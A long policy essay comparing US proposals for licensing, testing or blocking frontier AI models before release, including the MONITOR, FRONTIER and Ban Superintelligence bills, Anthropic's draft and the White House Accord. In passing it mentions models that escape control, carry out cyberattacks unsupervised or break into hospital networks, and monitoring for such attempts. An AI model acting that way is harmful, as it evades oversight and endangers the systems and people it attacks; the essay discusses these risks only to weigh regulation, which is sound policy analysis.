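In September 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that built advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have had to manage its risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. Two years later, in S. 2938, they asked only that developers take part in testing.

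Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led a narrower attempt in 2024. He and three other senators first published a framework limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. In December he introduced a bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which would have placed the office in the Commerce Department. Romney retired a few weeks later, and the bill lapsed.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is a more detailed design. It covers only the largest AI projects and has two approval gates, one before a large training run and one before deployment, with monitoring after release. A developer therefore has to satisfy the regulator before spending most of its money, and again when there is a finished model to examine. Salvador acknowledges that companies might deploy without permission, and that the regulator would need to define what "ready" means, run experiments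 it could trust, spare models that are obviously safe and limit its own paperwork. The first gate partly answers the objection that most of the bills now before Congress would let a developer use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it.

The companies' views shifted. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By September 2026, he, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. Trump replied by asking when industry leaders had ever wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy," according to WLRN.

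Wanting to slow down does not mean accepting a license, however. The September accord that Altman, Amodei and Musk signed with Trump relies largely on voluntary steps such as hiring auditors. In early December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people "in control of the future," as Hashim and colleagues reported. OpenAI has talked of raising the limits on AI's intelligence gradually as safety methods improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. An agency would probably have to enforce such limits, so this is closer to Altman's 2023 position than to his 2025 one, but OpenAI, which once proposed a licensing agency, has not explicitly asked for one again.

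### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, as the centerpiece of a larger package. His office called the package a "major AI safety package" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a regulator that would have to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it, and states could keep stronger laws.

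Schiff had been moving in this direction for months. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argued that lawmakers had already failed once by letting social media companies regulate themselves. At that point he was most interested in placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and he wanted a law that no company could opt out of.

Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR relies on independent verification organizations to evaluate models, whereas the SAFE AI Act would have government staff do the testing. Under MONITOR's approach, the Commerce Department would not have to hire hundreds of scarce specialists before it could approve anything. But if developers choose and pay their own examiners, the examiners have a reason to please them. The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work, and investigators criticized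 that arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A regulator could avoid most of this conflict of interest by assigning the examiners itself and paying them from a common fund.

Hashim and colleagues also think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does when it asks companies to hold models back. If so, the bill might help developers as well as restrain them. A company has little to challenge in court when an official only asks for a delay. If a statute requires a license, a refusal is a formal decision, and under general administrative law a company can ask a judge to overturn it or to order an agency to stop stalling. Lawsuits are slow compared with AI releases, so a statutory deadline would protect developers better.

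### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a much broader bill on September 23. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and separate approval before deployment. These two approvals resemble Salvador's two gates.

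The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit its intellectual property.

With penalties that severe, the definition of superintelligence matters, and the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described it in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best models on sale today already qualify. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a considerably narrower definition, a system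 that exceeds human abilities across "most domains." Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The pause has no fixed end. Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm a secretary, and the staff would have to write rules, which usually takes federal agencies more than a year. The loss from delay in the earlier formula would apply to every advanced model at once, for as long as the department took. Sanders and Casar accept that loss because they think the danger is human extinction. In the release that Orlando Advocate reprinted, Sanders compared AI development to driving toward a cliff, where easing off the gas is not enough and the driver has to brake.

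Some people who build these systems support Sanders's bill. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It is still in committee, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. Democratic majorities will improve its chances of getting a hearing, but probably not its chances of surviving a veto.

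### Jayapal's charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would require developers to show in isolated government testing facilities that their high-risk systems are safe, according to Broadband Breakfast. Companies would have to build in an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. A company that behaved badly enough could lose its charter and its right to operate.

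Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, defended Jayapal's plan by noting that the country has required "banks, drug makers, and nuclear operators to meet public terms before they do business," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. The comparison with banks is weakest for the largest AI companies, because they would need their charters from Congress itself. Congress used to charter national banks, but since the 1860s an official called the comptroller of the currency has done so instead. The Second Bank of the United States lost its federal charter in 1836 because President Andrew Jackson had vetoed a renewal, after a fight as much about politics as banking. Under Jayapal's plan, OpenAI or Anthropic could face a similar fight every ten years, whatever its safety record.

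Much of the framework has little to do with dangerous models. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and would need union and public-interest representatives on their boards. The framework also doesn't define "AI company," so it is unclear whether a hospital group that trains its own diagnostic software would need a charter. These provisions may be worth having for other reasons, but they make the framework harder to defend as a safety measure and give more industries a reason to oppose it.

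### Approval in stages

A regulator could approve a useful model with restrictions instead of blocking it entirely over one bad test. Romney and his colleagues proposed several tiers of license in their 2024 framework. A low-risk model could get permission for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public in a limited form. The FDA restricts thalidomide in a similar way. It approved the drug in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, but only through a program in which doctors, pharmacies and patients have to register.

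The natural stages for releasing an AI model are a preview for vetted partners, general access online, and publication of the weights. Each stage is harder to reverse than the last, so each justifies more checking. The table again assumes, for illustration, that a model has a 1-in-500 chance of being dangerous and that testers catch half of dangerous models.

| Stage | Harm if the model is dangerous | Average saving from a review | Cost of each day's wait | Longest wait that pays |
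|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | $10 billion | $10 million | $2 million | 5 days |
| General access online | $200 billion | $200 million | $20 million | 10 days |
| Open weights, after online release | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | 100 days |

Delaying the release of open weights does less harm in the last row than in the earlier example because most customers can already use the model online. Staging therefore makes it easier to justify caution about releasing the weights, which can't be undone. The early stages also produce evidence. If a hundred security firms use a model for a month, the agency should learn more from their reports than from a laboratory test alone.

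Staged release has its own risks. An agency afraid of blame could keep a model at the preview stage indefinitely, effectively refusing to approve its full release. Early access to the strongest models is also valuable, so large companies with good lobbyists would probably be chosen as partners first. A law could limit both problems by setting a deadline for each stage and requiring published criteria for choosing partners.

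## The case for review with a limited power to block

Many lawmakers want frontier models examined but do not want companies to need an official's consent to release them. They would require developers to give testers access to their models but let each release go ahead unless someone found a serious danger. The government would have to justify any order to stop a release.

### Release by default

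The best argument for this position is that officials have to give reasons for keeping a model off the market. When release requires approval, an agency can hold a model back by asking for one more test, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the cause is caution, favoritism or a backlog. An agency that can only block a release has to state the danger in writing, and a court can review that claim. Administrative delays also hold up fewer safe models. If companies release 50 frontier models a year and one is dangerous, testers have to examine all 50 under either system, but a slow licensing office also delays the 49 safe ones.

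American merger review has worked roughly this way since the late 1970s. Companies planning a large merger notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and usually wait 30 days. In about 2 or 3 percent of cases, the agencies extend the wait by demanding more information. If they do nothing, the deal can close. To stop it, they normally have to persuade a federal judge.

A court can break up a merged company years later, at great cost, but nobody can recall published weights. The case for release by default therefore depends on whether a model's weights are published. If an approval requirement makes each release wait ten days longer than a blocking power would, the extra wait costs $200 million at the earlier illustrative figure of $20 million per day. With the earlier illustrative 1-in-500 chance that a model is dangerous, an open-weight model that could do $1 trillion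 of harm has an expected harm of $2 billion, so approval is worth the wait if it stops at least one in ten dangerous models that would otherwise be released. For an online model that could do $200 billion of harm, the expected harm is $400 million, and approval would have to stop at least half of them.

### The burden of proof

Supporters of approval reply that the side with the burden of proof loses unclear cases, and that testing AI models produces many of them. Suppose testers find that a model broke into three of 20 practice networks. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the company would have to convince the regulator that this was acceptable. Under a blocking power, officials would have to show that three successes amount to a serious danger, mostly using evidence the company controls.

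A law can also require an extreme danger before the government may block a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model only over an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escaping control.

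A single cyberattack can cause more than $1 billion in damage. The White House estimated that the NotPetya malware of 2017 cost about $10 billion. But a model that helped a thousand gangs steal $5 million each would cause $5 billion in losses, though no single theft would come close to the threshold. A company accused of helping weapon makers could also argue that the same help was already publicly available. And Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents the leading AI labs had recently disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials would have to act on a forecast of harm, which is harder to prove than harm that has already happened.

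### The proposals side by side

The main proposals differ most in whether the company has to wait and in who decides.

| Proposal | Models or companies covered | Who tests | Time before release | Who may block, and on what showing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Foundation models that Commerce Department rules would specify | NSA | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | NSA, by making recommendations the developer must generally carry out | General administrative law |
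| FRONTIER Act, July version | Models above 10^26 operations; regular assessment only for the largest developers | Private assessors licensed by Commerce | No waiting period | Commerce secretary, on imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce hearing, then federal court in Washington, D.C. |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Testing before internal use and before release | Commerce secretary, if release seems unacceptably dangerous | General administrative law |
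| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz talks | Models with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Undecided | The government, if it judges a model unsafe; limits undecided | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from the biggest developers | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | Periodic evaluation | Federal judge, at Commerce's request, on the risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Higher courts |

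The American AI Security Act, from Gottheimer and Lawler, is closer to licensing than its deadline suggests, because it limits how long officials can take but does much less to limit the grounds on which they can object. As MeriTalk describes it, the developer would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans, and do so again after a substantial modification. The NSA could recommend changes without finding a catastrophic risk. For example, it could recommend that the company remove a model's ability to write attack code, which security teams also use to test their own defenses.

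The SAFE AI Act draft starts testing earliest. Hashim and colleagues report that models would also have to meet safety standards set by the government, which also moves the draft toward licensing. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, regular testing would probably begin around September 2028, when today's frontier models will be out of date.

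Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz have not published the text of their bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), they want a duty of care, a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The dispute over who tests the models may be the hardest to settle, because Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts. A separate Senate bill for an AI Safety Board would have required access to a model 45 days before release, compared with the NSA's basic 30 days and maximum of 60, but Cruz blocked it in September.

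### The two versions of the FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act has no review period before release. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model, including its risk assessments, but could do so on launch day. The deeper checks would apply to companies rather than to individual releases. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed private assessor, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. Lighter duties, including an annual audit, would start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. These figures come from the introduced text and differ from the floor of $500 million a year given in some press coverage.

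"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so assessors would have to weigh gains in medicine or business against a small chance of disaster. Few safety engineers have been trained to do that. The assessors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for willful misconduct, so the main penalty for a bad assessment would be losing the license. This immunity should make firms more willing to take the job, but it also removes one reason to do it carefully.

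The bill describes this system but does little to set it up, a criticism made in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill gives a new under secretary of commerce many duties, but the only fee it requires from developers pays for a registration system. The office would need a separate budget from Congress to carry out those duties, which include licensing assessors, writing several sets of rules within 180 days and reading every incident report.

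LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that the House sent the bill to committee on July 23. Part of its appeal to Republicans was that it barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented this restriction as a way to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations."

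Trahan's revision drops that bargain. Her November 19 summary calls for "floor preemption," which would keep state laws in force if they are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lau and colleagues, summarizing Politico's reporting, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on. The revision keeps private testing organizations and a government power to block dangerous models. But Hashim and colleagues found it the least prescriptive of the three bills they compared, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A company could therefore meet every requirement and learn only after launch that officials thought its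 model too dangerous.

### A cabinet secretary or a judge

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary must consult the new under secretary but decides alone, and can issue a provisional order before the technical assessment is finished. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and can last 45 days. During that time, no court may review it unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional.

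The developer gets some protection in return. It can ask for a hearing, where the secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The order must include the conditions for lifting it. A longer order requires a full written finding and expires after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding, and at that stage the developer can go to court. Another clause bars any other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would make de facto licensing harder, though an official could still give a different reason, such as protecting government networks.

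Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge, not the executive branch, decide whether to block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which carried a Reuters account of Politico's reporting in October, independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

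Anthropic has a particular reason to want a judge involved, because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, mainly because it contains little rulemaking power and a weaker emergency power. He said someone who took safety seriously but distrusted the executive branch might still choose a weaker emergency power, because a president could use a strong one against a company he disliked.

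thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was much harsher. The blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. He also objected that the draft would override important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. A company that drafts the emergency power over its own products has an obvious conflict of interest, so this suspicion is reasonable. Bullock's point stands regardless of Anthropic's motives, though, and Congress could answer it without weakening the power very much. It could let the secretary stop a model at once and require a judge to review the order within a week.

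### What deemed approval has done elsewhere

A deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it can also let untested products through. Under a 1976 US law, a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, and could generally start production if the agency did not act within 90 days, or up to 180 with an extension. By 2005, according to the Government Accountability Office, the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of roughly one in ten of the 32,000 chemicals submitted. Only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data.

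In 2016, Congress required the EPA to make a finding on each new chemical before production could start. The agency then missed the 90-day deadline in most cases. Each side in the AI debate can cite this history, because the earlier policy of release by default let many chemicals through on little evidence, and requiring a finding created a backlog.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also raises the risk of thin evidence. The think tank's paper critiques a blueprint that would have the Commerce Department's CAISI check models before release, and warns that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity." If an agency could fully test ten models in 60 days and 14 arrived, four would be released without a complete examination, and a developer with something to hide might prefer to submit its model in a busy month. The paper also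 notes that with only about five leading labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors that does not exist yet.

Companies may also feel pressure to give an agency more time than the deadline allows. In merger review, companies sometimes withdraw their paperwork and refile it to give the agency another 30 days, because the alternative may be a longer investigation. An AI developer could do the same if the NSA hinted that it would otherwise recommend major changes. A deadline therefore offers less protection to companies that are unwilling to annoy the agency, which may include those that depend on federal contracts.

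One solution would be to let a company release its model online if the government misses the review deadline, but not to let it publish the weights. The company could still withdraw an online release if reviewers later found a problem.

### One model under three proposals

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model on day 0, gives testers access the same day and plans an online launch on day 30. The developer's staff have missed that the model can break into hospital networks on its own and could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage in one attack. The table shows when each proposal could stop the model, depending on whether the testers discover the danger on day 20 or day 70.

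| Proposal | Danger found on day 20 | Danger found on day 70 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Day 20, before launch | Too late: the model could launch on day 60 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Day 23 at the latest, if the secretary acts at once | Day 73, after 43 days on sale |
| Anthropic's draft | About day 25 with an emergency order, day 44 after a fuller hearing | About day 75 or day 94, after 45 or 64 days on sale |

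Under the American AI Security Act, the company has to wait for the NSA, so a warning on day 20 would come before release. The NSA could use its extension to keep testing until day 60. After that, the company could launch, and if officials found the danger on day 70, they would need a power in some other law to intervene.

The FRONTIER Act would not delay the launch, but its emergency power would apply before and after release. The assessor would have 72 hours to refer the danger to the secretary, who could suspend the model the same day. If the developer received the order on day 23, it would have until day 33 to request a hearing, and the secretary would have up to 30 days to rule. The provisional order would expire by day 68. The secretary could replace it with a 90-day order, which a judge could then review, or let it lapse without a judge having considered the evidence. This timeline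 assumes that the assessor was examining this model on day 20. Reports are due only every six months, so the assessor might not have been, unless the under secretary had ordered a special assessment.

Under Anthropic's draft, the day a block takes effect depends on the judge. The table assumes that, after the evaluators report, an emergency order takes two days and a contested hearing takes three weeks. The longer process would leave the model on sale for two weeks even if testers found the danger before launch.

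The outcome changes if the company publishes the weights on day 30, or on day 60 under the American AI Security Act. The FRONTIER Act's order would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, which would close the distillation gap in S. 2938 for suspended models. The order could bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, with fines of up to $10 million a day, but it could not retrieve copies from anyone else. A contested hearing under Anthropic's draft would also end too late to prevent the release. If testers needed until day 70, none of the three proposals would keep the weights private until they finished, but an approval requirement would.

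## The case against a mandatory check

Opponents object to a mandatory check because they expect the officials who approve models to be slow and open to pressure from politicians and large companies. Few of them claim that frontier models are safe, and many would fund more government testing or make companies liable for the damage their models cause.

The White House took this side in 2026, at least on paper. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any power to license models, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an influential adviser from outside the White House, had kept the order's testing voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. House Speaker Mike Johnson told an interviewer in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation," according to Solender. Senator Ted Cruz went further in 2025 with his SANDBOX Act,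 which would let AI companies ask the White House science office for two-year waivers from federal rules that hinder their products. Unlike a licensing law, the bill would require companies to get permission only to escape a rule, not to sell a product. Yet Cruz is also negotiating a bill that might let the government block unsafe models, so he may object less to federal power than to making companies get permission first.

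### Most uses are harmless

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for what he calls "permissionless innovation." R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes this as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Thierer (2025) testified at a House hearing on whether the country needed one national AI strategy instead of rules like California's.

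A general requirement for review before release would make everyone wait for new models because of the few people who want to build a weapon. Nearly all users want to do things like write software, translate a letter or understand a contract. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026), who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, compared models to publishing, where American law punishes fraud or defamation afterward and does not require approval of manuscripts. Even the narrow exception for former national security officials, who must submit their books for review, has led to years of disputes over delays. Castro also warned that foreign developers would keep publishing open-weight models whatever the US government did.

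*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a paper circulated in 2023 by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, made an early scholarly version of the case. They examined four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They asked whether each would reduce the harm it was meant for and whether anyone could carry it out, and licensing did badly on both counts. In response to the fear that chatbots would help people make biological weapons, they showed that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers, and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good. They also described a 2010 panic over synthetic biology in which the predicted disasters did not happen.

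The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker now, because no encyclopedia can find thousands of software vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's Mythos did in 2026. Regulating something other than the model also works better for some kinds of misuse than others. A person who wants to make a virus needs DNA, equipment and a place to work, all of which the government can watch, but a hacker needs little more than the model and an internet connection. Castro proposes fixing the insecure systems that hackers exploit, which is sensible but takes time.

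Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, thinks companies can provide that time themselves. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) notes that Anthropic found the danger in Mythos through its own tests and limited access without any government mandate, so that selected companies could improve their defenses first. This is good evidence of how Anthropic behaved in April 2026, but weaker evidence of how a competitor with an equally capable model and less money would behave.

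Delay also does less harm than it first appears to, because customers can keep using the previous model. A programmer who gets a better assistant in July instead of June loses one month of the improvement. That loss matters when millions of people share it, but it is the loss to weigh against the danger, and a staged release would reduce it further.

### The blame for saying yes

When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but people who die during its years-long review of an effective drug seldom know that the drug could have saved them. British doctors could prescribe the heart drug propranolol for angina from the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve that use until 1973. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argued that the same insistence on official approval would hold back AI.

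Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and 90 more days of testing would remove the risk. At an illustrative cost of $20 million a day, the public would pay $1.8 billion to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. The official who decides bears almost none of that cost but would take the blame for the disaster, so even a diligent official with no hostility to industry has a strong incentive to make the wrong choice and ask for the 90 days.

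This is probably the opponents' best argument, because it applies even to an honest agency with good tests. It applies most strongly to an open-ended approval requirement, such as the one in the MONITOR Act, and much less to S. 2938, which doesn't require official approval. Castro's example of slow review is less persuasive. The FAA can take five to nine years to review a new aircraft, but the manufacturer is still building and flying prototypes for much of that time, and the American AI Security Act would limit a review to 60 days.

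Agencies can also speed up when people complain. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and four years later Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for review deadlines. According to Guha and colleagues, the median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and by 2018 the median for standard drugs was 10.1 months. They also cite researchers who found that the FDA may have saved time by accepting weaker evidence.

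AI companies could complain far more effectively than patients. Patients rarely hear about a drug delayed in review, but millions of customers know that a new model is coming, and its developer can tell them that the agency is delaying it. An AI licensing agency might therefore be less cautious than the FDA of the 1960s, at least toward large companies. It could still be strict with newcomers that have no customers to complain for them.

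### Who can afford the process

One worry economists have about licensing is that its cost favors large companies. If a review costs $5 million in staff time and testing, a company with $20 billion in revenue would be barely affected, while a start-up that has raised $50 million would spend a tenth of its money. Guha and colleagues point to the drug industry, where one estimate put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $985 million and where new companies struggle to compete. They add that OpenAI was fairly obscure before ChatGPT.

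The other worry is that large companies will shape the rules through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulator. The R Street Institute applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase in 1983 for laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the closures let them sell more whiskey. In AI, the people who fear catastrophe would be the Baptists and the leading labs would be the bootleggers.

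There is some evidence for this. Lyons noted that economists were less surprised than most when Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, though Lyons did not doubt Altman's sincerity. The number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022, according to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), in which Guha, Lawrence and colleagues shortened their argument for policymakers. OpenAI published a complete blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

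A narrow threshold would address most of the first worry. If renting a chip like Nvidia's H100 costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $56 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments and idle chip time. A developer that can afford that can probably afford a $5 million review. The exception is a start-up that spends, say, $500,000 retraining someone else's very large open-weight model, because the review would cost ten times as much as the work.

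The remedy is to add a test of company size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that frontier AI laws cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Dean Ball also called S. 2938 a "veto point," so even a fierce critic of that bill can accept that some rules should apply to the biggest companies.

A narrow threshold does less about the second worry, regulatory capture, and could make it worse. An agency that oversees five companies will meet the same lawyers every week, hire from those companies and depend on their engineers to explain the models. It would not have many small developers arguing against the large ones. But the big companies have hardly pushed for licensing since 2023, and in 2025 Altman called approval before release "disastrous." Voluntary rules don't protect against capture either, since the companies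 can write those themselves.

Guha and colleagues recommended reporting of harmful incidents, outside audits under government supervision and stronger powers for existing agencies. Some of these measures would be compulsory. Much of their case is against building a large new licensing office before officials know enough to run it. Hawley and Blumenthal gave a similar reason for starting with an evaluation program.

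### Permission as a political weapon

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warned that an administration able to hold up a lab's product, and the revenue from it, could extract concessions that have nothing to do with safety. It cited China, where an algorithm registry started as a light requirement that applied after release. Over time, officials began to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and reflected "core socialist values."

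American courts would probably block a crude demand if a company dared to sue, but quieter demands are harder to stop. Castro pointed to Anthropic's recent dispute with the Defense Department, which would have gone very differently if the government could easily have stopped the company from selling any new model. An official could have held up a release by asking for more tests.

Opponents of licensing see the same risk in the voluntary program. The International Center for Law and Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised Trump's order for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warned that secret benchmarks and federal decisions about which models to cover could still become a gate that favors established companies. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room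 for overreach* expressed unease about the government's role in choosing "trusted partners."

By the summer, some opponents of a mandatory check had concluded that the informal system was more dangerous. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) still called FDA-style approval "deeply flawed." But he argued that a licensing law would at least make officials publish their reasons, stay within powers defined by Congress and face appeals. When the government used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline in June, the company had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside knew what would make a model safe enough to return. The left-leaning Center for American Progress objected in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration had reportedly finished its "voluntary framework"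 in August and then declined to publish it.

The argument from political abuse, on which Cato and the Center for American Progress agree, is strong against broad discretion, whether officials exercise it under a licensing law or through informal pressure such as a phone call. It supports having no check at all only if the government would then leave companies alone, and in 2026 it did not. Unlike informal pressure, however, a licensing law would give every later administration power over every release. Short deadlines, narrow grounds for refusal and quick access to a judge would limit that power without removing it.

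### The White House Accord

Instead of a mandatory check, the administration prefers a promise. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. The company signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

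Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it again, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also quotes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

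The White House gave dates later, after a meeting on December 3. It said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

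Speed is the best thing about the accord. If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors three months after signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. But the government will not choose the auditors, and they have no single method for their tests, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. If an auditor found in January that a company's monitoring had missed a model breaking into outside computers, the auditor would tell the board committee. None of the four layers includes telling the government or the public, or stops the company from releasing the model while it works on a fix.

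Senator Blumenthal mocked the idea of a "morally binding" pledge because companies face no fine for breaking one and no official has the job of enforcing it. His objection is slightly too strong, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that this power could support claims against AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A company could face such a claim for advertising an independent audit it never held, but probably not for holding a weak one.

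Earlier promises give some idea of how long such pledges last. In 2023, President Biden persuaded leading AI companies to commit to security testing and information sharing. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said yes, according to its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The companies had made some progress on testing and cybersecurity and less on public reporting, but it was unclear how much they would have done without the pledges.

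### Paying for harm afterward

The second alternative is liability, under which a company could release any model it liked but would have to pay for any damage the model caused. Lyons prefers this to licensing because lawsuits produce evidence, case by case, about which designs hurt people, and industry standards can develop from the results.

Sen. Josh Hawley has favored lawsuits for years. At the 2023 hearing where Altman proposed a licensing agency, Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" (Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*). A month later he said that an individual right to sue was generally more effective than giving power to administrators (The Kansas City Star, *Josh Hawley's solution to concerns about artificial intelligence?*, 2023).

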